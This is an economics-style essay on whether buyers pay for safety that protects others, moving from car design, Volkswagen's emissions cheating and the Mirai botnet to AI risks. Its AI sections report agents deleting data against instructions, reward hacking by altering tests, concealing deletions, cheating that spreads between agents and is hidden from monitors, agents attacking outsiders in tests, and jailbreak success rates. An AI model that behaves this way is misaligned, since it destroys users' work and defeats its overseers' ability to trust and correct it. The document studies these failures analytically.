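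At first the minimum pedestrian score was so low that it hardly constrained anyone. Euro NCAP's *New rating to play starring role in improving car safety* (2009) reports that four of the first six cars tested under the new system got five stars. Only one of the six, the four-star Subaru Impreza, did reasonably well on pedestrian protection. The average pedestrian score was 16.8 out of 36 points in 2009, according to Strandroth and colleagues, and it rose to 19.1 in 2010. The 2012 minimum, more than 21 points, was above both averages.

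Manufacturers seem to have prepared for Euro NCAP's stricter rules. In a leaflet about the new system's first year, Euro NCAP (2010) reported that manufacturers were paying much more attention to pedestrians. Euro NCAP's *When innovation and a world first brings higher vehicle safety* (2012) covers six models tested under the stricter rules. The Volvo V40 had the world's first pedestrian airbag, which lifts the hood and covers part of the windshield frame, and it scored a record 88% for pedestrian protection. Isuzu's D-Max pickup scored 51%, far better than the previous model's single star but still too low for a five-star rating.

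The European law of 2005 deserves some of the credit, but scores were still rising several years later as Euro NCAP raised its minimum.

The United States offers a rough comparison because it had no law requiring softer car fronts and, until recently, no official pedestrian rating. Matthew Avery, Euro NCAP's director of strategic development, told WardsAuto that American vehicles are well below European standards for protecting pedestrians in a crash. Avery has an interest in praising Euro NCAP's standards, and Americans also buy more pickups. Still, if customers had been willing to pay much for a softer hood, a manufacturer could have advertised one without waiting for the government.

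Equipment that protects others may come with a car even when the buyer didn't ask for it. Pieters (2019), in *Morality in the preference for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, cites a Dutch survey of people whose cars had features such as automatic emergency braking, which can save pedestrians as well as the driver. Among business drivers, only 12% said road safety was their main reason for having the features, while 37% named comfort and 42% said the features had come as part of a package.

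### Heavier cars

A softer hood reduces the driver's safety only slightly, but a lighter car can reduce it a lot. Heavy cars protect their occupants but endanger people in other cars. Bonnefon and colleagues surveyed people about a similar conflict involving imaginary self-driving cars, but people choosing the weight of a real car spend their own money.

Anderson and Auffhammer (2011), in *Pounds that Kill*, estimated how a vehicle's weight affected the chance that somebody in the other vehicle died in a two-vehicle collision. They used police reports from eight American states, covering 4.8 million vehicles, and looked up each vehicle's weight from its identification number. Their estimates allowed for factors such as the weather, road type, seat belts and the drivers' ages.

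When two vehicles collided, an extra 1,000 pounds in one raised the chance of a death in the other by 47%. Being hit by a pickup, minivan or sport utility vehicle (SUV) rather than a car of the same weight raised the chance by about 40%. Stiff frames and high fronts could explain this second effect, though people who buy such vehicles may also drive more aggressively.

Aggressive driving is less likely to explain the effect of weight. If drivers of heavy cars had worse crashes, collisions between two equally heavy cars should be deadlier than collisions between two light ones. Anderson and Auffhammer found no such pattern. The effect also persisted when they compared vehicles of the same make and model.

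In one version of the analysis, extra weight protected a vehicle's occupants about as much as it endangered people in the other vehicle. For every 10,000 collisions, an extra 1,000 pounds meant about 10 fewer with a death inside that vehicle and about 10 more with a death in the other one. The first figure is less certain, because it doubled when Anderson and Auffhammer accounted for drivers' ages. But if the two effects are about equal, buyers who pay for weight to be safe are mostly shifting the risk to other people.

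Anderson and Auffhammer call the shift to heavier cars an arms race. When everyone buys a heavier car, nobody gains much protection from anyone else, and everyone pays for more steel and fuel. A buyer who chooses a lighter car for other people's sake only makes their own family less safe.

They estimate the total danger to others at $1.08 per gallon of gasoline. A driver who uses 500 gallons a year would therefore impose about $540 of risk on other people. A buyer who counts 9% of strangers' losses, like the typical buyer in the Zurich market, would pay about $49 a year to avoid this. Most people who want a roomy car, or fear for their children in a small one, would still buy the heavy car.

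We can't tell from the popularity of heavy cars how much buyers care about harming others, because most buyers have probably never seen these figures. Buyers do respond to what weight costs them. The average new American car or light truck lost more than 800 pounds between 1975 and 1980, when gasoline became expensive and the government introduced fuel-economy standards. It had regained all of that weight by 2005, after gasoline became cheap again.

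Lawsuits and insurance make drivers pay for only part of the danger they pose to others, because drivers are liable only if they were negligent, and few could pay for a death. The US Department of Transportation valued a life at $5.8 million, while the minimum insurance that 44 states required drivers to carry was $25,000 or less for each person they injured.

### Volkswagen's diesels

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of cheating on emissions tests. About 11 million of its diesel cars worldwide contained software that detected a test and cleaned up the exhaust only while the test lasted. On the road, the cars gave off far more nitrogen oxides than the rules allowed, and most of the people who breathed the fumes had never bought a Volkswagen.

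Volkswagen's shares lost about a third of their value, roughly €25 billion, in two days. Nobody knew at the time what the legal bill would be, so an event study can't cleanly separate the effect of expected legal costs on the share price from the effect of damage to the company's reputation. The bill eventually passed €30 billion, enough to explain the whole fall if investors had foreseen it.

Customers did not abandon the company in large numbers. The Volkswagen group sold about 10.3 million vehicles in 2016, up from 9.9 million in 2015. In the United States, sales of Volkswagen-brand cars fell by about 8% in 2016. But the company had stopped selling new diesels there, which had made up around a fifth of its American sales, so sales would probably have fallen even if no customer had been angry. Volkswagen also offered discounts after the scandal, and sales figures alone don't show how many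 buyers it would have lost without them.

The resale prices of the affected diesels are even harder to interpret. A used-car buyer who offered less for one might have been concerned about the harm its exhaust did to other people, but might also have feared that the eventual repair would make the car slower or less fuel-efficient. Owners also had reason to feel cheated, since many had paid extra for what Volkswagen advertised as "clean diesel."

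The main American settlement, worth up to $14.7 billion, set aside about $10 billion to buy back cars and compensate their owners, and $2.7 billion to reduce pollution. Most of the money therefore went to the company's customers, even though the scandal was about air pollution.

### Cameras that attack strangers' networks

In 2016, a malicious program called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of household devices, mostly security cameras, video recorders and internet routers. It searched the internet for devices that still had their factory passwords and logged in to them. Its operators could then order all the devices to flood a target with traffic until the target stopped working.

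On October 21, 2016, attackers used cameras and other devices infected with Mirai malware against Dyn, a company that helped web browsers find websites. Twitter, Netflix and many other sites became hard to reach for hours in parts of the United States and Europe. Most owners of the infected cameras noticed nothing, because the cameras kept recording.

Even if the owners had known about the problem, they would have had little reason to pay for a safer camera. Suppose an attack with 100,000 cameras did $10 million worth of damage, or $100 per camera, and a secure model would have cost $10 more. The added security would have prevented ten times as much harm as it cost. But a buyer who counted 9% of the damage would have paid only $9 extra, and a selfish buyer would have paid nothing extra. A manufacturer that spent the $10 would have lost customers to cheaper rivals.

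Manufacturers faced some consequences. Xiongmai, a Chinese company whose parts were in many of the infected devices, recalled some of its products in the United States after the attack. But neither Xiongmai nor the devices' owners paid for the hours that other companies' websites were down.

Buyers do have one selfish reason to want a secure camera, since an intruder might watch them through it. A label promising that strangers can't see into the living room might therefore sell cameras, and a better password would also protect other people's networks. But the label would not cover every weakness, because a manufacturer could encrypt the video and still leave the device open to use in an attack.

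Governments eventually regulated default passwords. Since 2020, California has required connected devices that people can log in to from outside the home to have reasonable security, such as a unique password for each device or a prompt to set a new one before first use. Britain banned common default passwords on consumer devices in 2024.

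## Which AI risks fall on the buyer

Some AI risks fall mainly on the buyer, while others fall mainly on third parties, as they did with the hijacked cameras. The buyer is whoever pays for the system, often a company. How much a selfish buyer will pay for safety depends on who gets hurt, whether choosing another system would change the danger, and whether the victims can make the buyer pay. The table shows how these factors apply to ten risks.

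| Risk | Who gets hurt | Would choosing another system change the risk? | Can victims make the buyer pay? | Buyer's share of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | The buyer | Yes | The buyer is the victim | Most |
| Leaked data | The buyer and people whose data it holds | Yes | Often, under privacy law | Most |
| Agents that damage the buyer's own systems | The buyer | Yes | The buyer is the victim | Most |
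| Agents that cheat on tasks | The buyer | Yes | The buyer is the victim | Most |
| Errors that mislead the buyer's customers | The customers | Yes | Yes, but few will bother | Some |
| Biased decisions about applicants | The applicants | Yes | Only if they find out | Some |
| Flattering advice | The user and people close to them | Yes | Almost never | Some, often unnoticed |
| Misuse by other customers | Outsiders | Barely | No | Almost none |
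| Agents that attack outsiders | Outsiders | Yes | Perhaps, if they can trace the agent | Little so far |
| Catastrophic misalignment | Everyone | Barely | No | A tiny fraction |

The last column is a judgment based on the other three, and a new law or court ruling could change it.

### Mistakes, leaks and deleted files

If a model invents a clause when it summarizes a contract, the company that relied on the summary loses money. Buyers can reduce this risk by choosing a different model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review of the field, includes results from a 6,000-question test by the firm Artificial Analysis. The test measures how often a model makes up an answer when it doesn't know the right one. The rates for 26 models ranged from 22% to 94%. In the fall of 2026, Artificial Analysis measured 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

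A leak can expose a company's plans and its customers' bank details. Those customers didn't buy the AI system, but the law can make the company pay for their losses. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), victims can claim compensation, and fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. Buyers also want protection for their own sake. Participants in the data-leak experiment bid more for a privacy label than they expected to lose without it.

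AI agents carry out tasks by themselves, such as running programs and editing files, so they can do damage directly. In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a customer's live database after the customer had told it not to change anything. Replit's chief executive apologized, and within days the company began separating customers' test databases from their live ones. Replit had a reason to act even without a lawsuit, because customers would leave if its agent destroyed their work.

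Many users have similar complaints. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, mostly from sites where programmers discuss their tools. An AI classifier labeled 622 of them as destructive actions. Of these, it rated 121 as severe, meaning critical or irreversible harm, and 79% as minor or negligible. Nobody has verified the reports, and people seldom post about agents that behave well, so the figures don't show how often agents do damage. The reports also come from users, who would often not know if their agent had hurt someone else.

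### Agents that cheat on the job

AI agents sometimes pass a check without doing the work. For example, an agent asked to fix a program might change the test that would reveal the bug. Researchers call this reward hacking. It is a failure of alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, and the first person it hurts is the customer who wanted the program fixed.

The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It shows how often agents built on 20 models cheat. Each model's rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

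| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in these rates may be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. Chance can't explain the difference between 0.8% and 50.9%.

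A selfish company should be willing to pay for a lower rate of cheating. Suppose its agents do 1,000 tasks a month that offer a tempting shortcut, and each cheat costs $50 to find and fix. At Gray Swan's rates, Gemini 4 Neon would cheat 80 times, costing $4,000, and GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat 8 times, costing $400. If the models were otherwise equal, the company would pay up to $3,600 a month more for Astra. The number of tasks and the cost per cheat are made up, and ordinary work may offer fewer shortcuts than the test.

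Even when a loss stays within a large company, it can fall on people who didn't choose the AI agent. If an agent deletes a file, the company bears the whole loss, but the team that chose the agent may not, because the file may have belonged to another team. A manager who picks the cheapest agent for one department can therefore overlook the risk to other departments, much as the buyer of a pickup can overlook the risk to other people on the road.

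Whether an agent has cheated can depend on how clearly the user described the task. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) describes an earlier Astra model playing chess in a test of its "ability". The model secretly used a chess program in all 20 games and lost none of them. When Hoang added a definition of the model's own ability as its own reasoning, it didn't use the program in any of five games. A customer may therefore be able to prevent some cheating with better instructions, at no extra cost. But few customers would think to define "ability", and the model's failure to mention the chess program is hard to blame on an ambiguous word.

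### Customers, applicants and families

Some AI errors hurt people who deal with the buyer. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterward, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada refused the refund and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

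Under the ruling, an airline is responsible for what its chatbot tells customers. But most people won't go to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars. If one misled customer in ten made a claim and recovered the full loss, the airline would pay for a tenth of the harm, the same share that a buyer with a *κ* of 0.1 would have counted anyway. The airline might lose more from customers who never complain and book with a competitor next time.

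Job applicants have even less power over a company that treats them unfairly, because they usually can't tell why it rejected them. In 2023, the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a lawsuit by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. According to the commission, the company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, which ruled out more than 200 qualified applicants. One of them found out by reapplying with a later date of birth and getting an interview.

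Employers lose something when hiring software rejects qualified older applicants, but the loss may be too small to notice if enough qualified younger ones remain. An employer that fears lawsuits has a stronger reason to pay for fair software, and that fear depends on how likely applicants are to find out that the software treated them unfairly.

Flattering advice is harder to classify, because the buyer may enjoy it. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to stop speaking to their sister after an argument, and it tells them they are completely right. The user feels understood, but if they cut off contact, the sister loses a sibling. The user may also end up worse off and never connect this with the chatbot.

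In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it. Stanford HAI also describes a benchmark called INTIMA, which tested how four models respond to people looking for companionship. Behaviors that deepen attachment, such as wrongly agreeing with users or isolating them from other people, were more common than behaviors that set limits. Gray Swan publishes scores for flattery too, but people who enjoy flattery have little reason to look for a model with less of it, even though it can harm the people around them.

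### Risks that other people bear

In August 2025, after the American retailer Joann Fabrics went bankrupt, scammers set up fake copies of its website and took shoppers' payment details. Cybersecurity experts told reporters that AI tools had made such copying far easier, according to Stanford HAI. The harm fell on people shopping for cheap fabric, while other customers of whatever AI tools the scammers used lost nothing.

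Those other customers could not have done much about it either. Suppose a company has 100 million subscribers and criminals use its models to do $1 billion of damage a year, or $10 per subscriber. A subscriber who leaves doesn't stop any of the criminals, although the lost revenue might encourage the company to improve its safeguards. Even if we generously assume that each departure prevents $10 of damage a year, someone who gives strangers' losses 9% of the weight of their own would pay only 90 cents a year to switch.

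Buyers have less reason to pay for protection against misuse than they had to pay for the harmless product in the Zurich experiment, where choosing it was certain to spare a bystander. Even a very kind buyer might reasonably decide that switching products is pointless when the risk is misuse, and that donating to a charity for fraud victims would do more good.

Developers have sometimes admitted that buyers won't pay for such safeguards. Askell and colleagues cite Microsoft, which called for laws on facial recognition in 2018. Governments can use the technology to suppress dissent, and a company that can't be held liable for this may spend more on safeguards than it earns from them.

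When a buyer's own agent attacks an outsider, the buyer's choice of system matters a lot. Such attacks have happened in tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Models from OpenAI and Anthropic also attacked "real people and organizations" during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Muncaster's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026).

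If a customer's agent did this during ordinary work, the victim might well sue the customer, and the police would question the customer too. But the victim would have to trace the attack first, and courts have barely begun to decide who is responsible for an agent's actions. This row of the table is the most likely to change. A few large judgments against companies that use agents would give other companies a selfish reason to check how their agents treat strangers.

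Courts could not make buyers pay for the harm from catastrophic misalignment. It would be impossible to single out a buyer that contributed a billionth of the risk, and if the disaster destroyed the courts, nobody could collect damages.

### A different list of externalities

Faivre and Cen list eight kinds of harm from AI that may be externalities. One is false outputs, which the table lists as falling mostly on the buyer. Faivre and Cen reason that AI makes text easy to produce and leaves users, websites and public institutions to check it. People who rely on AI spend time verifying its answers and correcting decisions based on false ones, and the company that sold the system does not pay for that time.

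The disagreement arises because Faivre and Cen ask whether the companies that profit from AI bear its costs, while a rating's effect on sales depends on whether the buyer bears them. An accountant who spends two hours a week checking a chatbot's sums has a good reason to pay for one that makes fewer mistakes.

Faivre and Cen anticipate this answer, arguing that nearly all generative AI makes things up, so even perfect competition would not put these costs into the price. That would hold if all systems were equally unreliable, but scores on the Artificial Analysis test vary widely, so buyers do have a choice. Their argument works better for false claims that spread, because readers who believe a published medical fact that a model invented did not choose that model.

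The table also treats privacy differently from Faivre and Cen. It covers data that buyers give to an AI system, while Faivre and Cen include personal information that developers collected to train it. The people described in that training data may never have used AI, and a customer loses nothing when those people's details are exposed.

The two lists mostly agree on bias, cyberattacks and catastrophic risk. Faivre and Cen add that the possibility of a catastrophe harms people even if it never happens, because they live in fear and spend money on precautions. They also include lost jobs, pollution, and the electricity and water that data centers use. In 2025, for example, the utility AEP Ohio told households to expect a $27 increase in their electricity bills, partly because of demand from data centers. Safety ratings don't usually measure any of this.

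The list of third-party harms rightly leaves out agents that cheat or delete the buyer's files, because those harms fall on the buyer. It also leaves out flattering advice, which probably belongs on it because such advice affects the user's family and friends.

### What companies worry about

If the table is right, companies should worry most about the risks in its upper rows. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) describes a survey of about 500 organizations in December 2025 and January 2026. Respondents were responsible for AI risk management or investment decisions, or were experts in these areas. Stanford HAI, which worked on the survey with McKinsey, published the full list of 15 risks that respondents could choose from, and the table shows ten of them.

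| Risk | Considered it relevant | Were acting to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% |
| Regulatory compliance | 63% | 53% |
| Privacy | 54% | 44% |
| Autonomous or unintended actions | 44% | 29% |
| Equity and fairness | 30% | 22% |
| Job losses | 16% | 11% |
| Environmental impact | 14% | 6% |
| National security | 12% | 6% |
| Physical safety | 7% | 5% |

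The order is close to what you would expect from self-interested organizations, with risks that mainly cost them money at the top and risks that mostly affect other people at the bottom.

The list included neither misuse by other customers nor catastrophe. The closest item to a loss of control was "autonomous/unintended system actions", which the researchers added in 2025 and which also covers an agent that deletes its owner's files. So we can't know from the survey how many companies would have ticked misuse. Two organizations wrote a list of 15 AI risks for businesses and left misuse out, which suggests that they didn't think of it as a business's problem.

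The low figures could also reflect how companies use AI. A bank that uses it to write letters has little reason to consider physical safety relevant, however much it cares about strangers. A fairer measure of concern is how often companies act on the risks they consider relevant. Assuming that every company that acted on a risk also considered it relevant, 96% of those that considered inaccuracy relevant acted on it, compared with 50% for national security and 43% for the environment. But the figure was 73% for fairness and 66% for unintended actions, so companies don't always act more readily on risks to themselves.

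Laws probably explain much of the attention to privacy. Sixty percent of organizations said the GDPR had influenced their decisions about responsible AI, more than named any other rule. Only 12% said no rules had influenced them. These companies may protect strangers' data because breaking the rules is expensive.

Respondents to other surveys reported similar worries. The insurance broker Gallagher (2026) surveyed more than 1,200 businesses and found that data protection and errors were their top challenges. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reports that 44% of respondents to a survey by the accounting firm KPMG named cybersecurity and misuse by their own employees as their most serious problems.

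Companies spend substantial sums on the risks they bear. In one survey, 41% of organizations with at least $30 billion in revenue expected to invest $25 million or more in responsible AI. In the same survey, 62% of respondents named security and risk concerns as a main obstacle to using agents on a large scale. A developer that removed those concerns would sell more agents.

### What buyers can compare and what contracts promise

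Until recently, a buyer who cared about misuse would have struggled to compare models. Stanford HAI looked at which test results seven leading developers had published for their main models. Nearly all reported scores on tests of ability, such as mathematics and programming. Most results for nine tests of safety and responsibility were missing, and only one model, Claude Opus 4.5, had results for more than two of them. Developers also test their models privately, but buyers don't see those results and so can't compare them.

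Contracts also focus on the customer's own risks. In their standard business terms in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic promised not to train models on customers' data by default, offered to defend customers against some copyright claims, and limited their own liability to roughly what the customer had paid over the previous year. Both companies also forbade customers to use the models for purposes such as fraud or weapons. But neither promised any customer that it would stop other customers from doing so, and few customers would have paid extra for such a promise.

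Governments sometimes ask AI suppliers to protect third parties as well as the buyer. The European Union has optional model contract clauses for public buyers. The 2025 version for high-risk systems requires suppliers to manage risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. This protects people who never signed the contract, such as a family whose benefits depend on the system's decision. Because that family can vote, a public authority has a reason to ask for this protection that a private company may lack.

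### When reliability protects other people

Buyers who pay for reliable agents may protect outsiders without meaning to, as buyers of good brakes do. Whether this happens depends on how training affects a model's behavior outside the tasks that customers see.

*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* provides evidence that small and large misbehavior are related. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to cheat on tasks where cheating did only minor harm. Its cheating rate then rose from 28% to 78% on tasks where it could cheat only by causing significant harm. When they trained it to cheat on tasks that nobody was supervising, the rate at which it evaded supervision in order to cheat rose from 23% to 50%.

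A model that learns to cut corners on a customer's spreadsheet may become more dangerous to everyone. It would be more useful to know whether customers who pay for models that don't cheat on spreadsheets also get models that behave better when the stakes are high. The experiment makes this plausible, but it only trained a model to cheat, and training a model out of a habit in one setting may not remove it in others.

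Gray Swan evidently sees a connection, since it classifies cheating on ordinary tasks as "loss of control", one of its catastrophic risks. It also tests how easily people can trick models into helping with chemical or biological weapons. Three new models rank in the same order on all three scores.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Chance of getting help with chemical weapons | Chance of getting help with biological weapons |
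|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The last two columns show the chance of success in a single attempt. Three models is a small sample, and two of them are from OpenAI, which may simply spend more on both kinds of safety. The order changes for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to take control of an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads, such as a web page. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest on this test. Being good at one kind of safety evidently doesn't make a model good at all of them.

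Askell and colleagues distinguish between safe systems, which reliably work as intended, and secure systems, which people can't easily misuse. Customers test safety whenever they use a product, but security depends on how well the system withstands people who are trying hard to break it. A failure rate low enough to please customers may do little to stop a criminal who keeps trying. If each attempt to get help with a chemical weapon had an independent 1.4% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 76% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, a company might notice the attempts and close the account.

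Better safeguards against misuse can also make a product worse for honest customers. A model that refuses every question about toxic gases is hard to use for making chemical weapons, but it also can't help a chemistry teacher or a firefighter who needs to know about them. Customers then have a selfish reason to prefer the less secure model.

### Dangers that daily use does not reveal

A system can work well for years and still be dangerous in situations its buyer never sees. Suppose an agent does something disastrous in one task out of a million. A company that gives it 10,000 tasks has a 1% chance of seeing this happen, and would be right to call the agent reliable. If all customers together gave the same agent 100 million tasks a day, there would be about 100 disasters a day. The danger would be even harder to notice if the agent misbehaved only in unusual circumstances, such as when it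 had access to a power grid.

Working with other agents can also change how a model behaves. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) showed that cheating spreads, in experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheating accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% cheated. A buyer who tested one agent by itself would have missed this.

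Buyers can use another AI system to monitor their agents, but such monitors miss some problems. The UK's AI Security Institute uses one to look for cheating in its own tests, and treats the resulting figures as minimums because the monitor may miss some cases.

Developers can also make cheating harder to see while trying to stop it. During training, they may use a monitor to catch cheating and penalize the model for it. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) warns that this can teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. Customers would see less cheating and might pay more for the model, even though some of the cheating was only better hidden.

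Hu and colleagues instead confined what the model learned from the cheating their monitor caught to a separate set of the model's internal numbers, which they deleted after training. This prevented even some cheating that the monitor missed, while the model still learned to do the task. They tested the method only on small models with simple monitors. A customer comparing two finished models would have trouble telling which was trained this way, because the models differ in cheating that monitors don't catch.

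## What AI users did when the safety of others was at stake

Customers can't see most of the harm an AI company might do to other people, but they sometimes read about it in the news. In 2026, several scandals and disputes gave AI users a reason to leave one company for another. Their choices are imperfect evidence of how much they cared about other people's safety, because companies also released new models and ran advertising campaigns in the same months.

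### The ChatGPT boycott

On February 27, 2026, Anthropic lost its contract with the Pentagon after refusing to let the military use its model Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. The Defense Department had agreed to limits similar to Anthropic's, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). A campaign called QuitGPT nevertheless accused OpenAI of allowing "killer robots and mass surveillance" and urged people to stop using ChatGPT.

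The most widely reported figure comes from Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates app usage. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that 295% more people in the United States deleted the ChatGPT app on Saturday than on Friday. This is the change in daily deletions, not the share of users who deleted the app. If one user in 1,000 deletes the app on an ordinary day, a 295% increase would raise that to about four in 1,000.

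| What Sensor Tower measured | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| US deletions of the ChatGPT app | February 28, compared with the day before | +295% |
| US deletions of the ChatGPT app | March 9–15, compared with the app's average | About +200% |
| One-star reviews in Apple's App Store | February 28, compared with the day before | +775% |
| US visits to ChatGPT's website | March 1, compared with the week before | −17% |
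| Americans using the app each day | March 1, compared with the week before | −2% |
| People worldwide using the app each day | March 2, compared with the day before | +3% |

The anger lasted longer than a weekend. Huang (2026) reports in *State of AI 2026* that deletions peaked in the week of March 9–15, at about three times the usual rate. If, to take a made-up figure, one user in 1,000 normally deletes the app each day, four weeks at triple that rate would remove an extra 5.6% of users, which would matter to OpenAI. Some of those users might not be lost, though, because people who delete an app can reinstall it or use the website.

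The number of people using ChatGPT changed much less than the number deleting it. The 17% fall in website visits may partly reflect the day of the week, because Lee compares a Sunday with Monday, February 23, and people probably use chatbots less on Sundays. The marketing scholar Daniel McCarthy said in the Robert H. Smith School of Business' *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn’t Zero-Sum* (2026) that OpenAI's active users were "basically flat" in the immediate aftermath, while Anthropic's rose sharply. He thinks the dispute drew new attention to AI assistants in general, so newcomers may have replaced the people who left.

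QuitGPT claimed that more than 2.5 million people had taken part. The Business Standard's *Over 2.5m users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal* explains that this figure was based on website pledges, social media shares and data on app use, so it may include people who only shared a post. ChatGPT had more than 900 million users at the time, so even if all 2.5 million had left, they would have made up less than 0.3% of the total. Pearl (2026) notes in *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half* that the campaign later raised its claim to 4 million.

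Claude became the top app in Apple's US App Store. That ranking mostly reflects new downloads, and ChatGPT's mobile audience was still about 60 times as large as Claude's. Claude had more daily US downloads than ChatGPT only from March 1 to March 5, although ChatGPT's lead was much smaller afterward than before.

Some of Claude's gains probably lasted at least a month. Epoch AI, a research group, surveyed American adults with the pollster Ipsos and found that 3.0% had used Claude in the past week in early March, 4.4% in mid-March and 4.3% in early April. If the increase is real, it amounts to about 3.5 million people. But each estimate is based on only 50 to 90 Claude users, and the first survey took place after the boycott had begun, so the surveys don't show how many people used Claude before the boycott.

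### What else was changing

ChatGPT's share of the market for AI assistants fell from more than half at the start of the year to 46.4% by the end of May. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) measures market share by counting the different people who use each assistant's app or website. Fortune (2026) took a jump in deletions as a sign that users care whether they can trust a brand.

The boycott can't explain the whole decline in ChatGPT's share, because Google's Gemini was also gaining share and Google had played no part in the dispute. At the end of May, Gemini had 27.7% of the market and Claude had 10.3%. Huang attributes Gemini's growth to its place on Android phones and in Google's other services. ChatGPT was still gaining users while its share fell, and its app passed a billion monthly users in May.

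Claude was winning customers before OpenAI signed its deal. Consumer spending on it began to rise sharply around the end of 2025, according to card data in Frommer's *Claude is getting consumers to spend real money on AI* (2026). eMarketer's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* reports that new subscriptions rose fastest from late January through February. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was in the news for part of that period, but Anthropic had also launched new products and run a Super Bowl commercial mocking the ads in ChatGPT.

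A better model can attract customers even when there is no scandal. In October 2026, the National Bureau of Economic Research published a study of card payments by 174 million American consumers. *Paying AI users switch readily with retention rates of less than 50%* (Kitson, 2026) reports that when OpenAI or Anthropic releases a better model, the share of its rival's customers who start paying for it rises by about 25%. For example, if 4% normally did so each month, 5% would after the release.

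Anthropic's paying customers tripled between January and April 2026. Kitson links this to the release of Claude 4.6 in February, but the boycott happened during the same months, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The size of the increase is also uncertain. Another set of card data, covering about 28 million consumers, shows a rise of roughly 75% from January to mid-May, according to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026).

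AI subscribers also leave for ordinary reasons. Only about 45% of OpenAI's new paying customers are still subscribed after a year, and the figures for Anthropic and Google are lower. A count of people who canceled in March would therefore include many who would have canceled anyway.

The closest thing to a test of loyalty is YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention*, which used e-mailed receipts to follow about 43,000 Americans who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of 2025. Six months later, after the boycott, 80.4% of those who had paid only for ChatGPT still subscribed to it. So did 72.5% of those who had also been paying for Claude, even though they already had a substitute. Of those who had paid for both, 24.7% ended up with only Claude and 5.0% with only ChatGPT.

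People who leave ChatGPT because Claude writes better code look the same in these data as people who leave in protest. A comparison with a six-month period without a boycott would help separate the two groups. YipitData also warns that it may miss some cancellations, which would make ChatGPT's customers look more loyal than they were.

### What leaving cost

Leaving ChatGPT cost most people very little money. Only about 3% of American households were paying for AI in February, according to Michigan Public (2026), so most people could exchange one free product for another. Subscribers could also switch without paying much more, because ChatGPT's basic $20 plan cost about the same as Claude's, which CBS News lists at $17 a month.

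Leaving ChatGPT still took some effort, and users could lose the preferences and history they had built up there. But Anthropic had recently released a tool for importing such memories, and many users were already familiar with a second assistant. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports that four in five of the 1,999 American users surveyed in June 2026 had tried more than one.

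We can put a rough upper limit on what people sacrificed by replacing ChatGPT with Claude. *What is Generative AI Worth?* describes experiments that measured how much Americans would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots for a month. In March 2026, the median was $11.40. People who switched still had a chatbot, so the typical person probably sacrificed much less. The mean was $124.50 because some people value chatbots very highly, and switching may have been a significant burden for a few of them.

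The boycott therefore shows that some people preferred a company they thought was more ethical when the choice was almost free. Similarly, shoppers bought more coffee with a Fair Trade label when its price stayed the same. Neither case shows how many people would pay a careful company enough to cover its costs.

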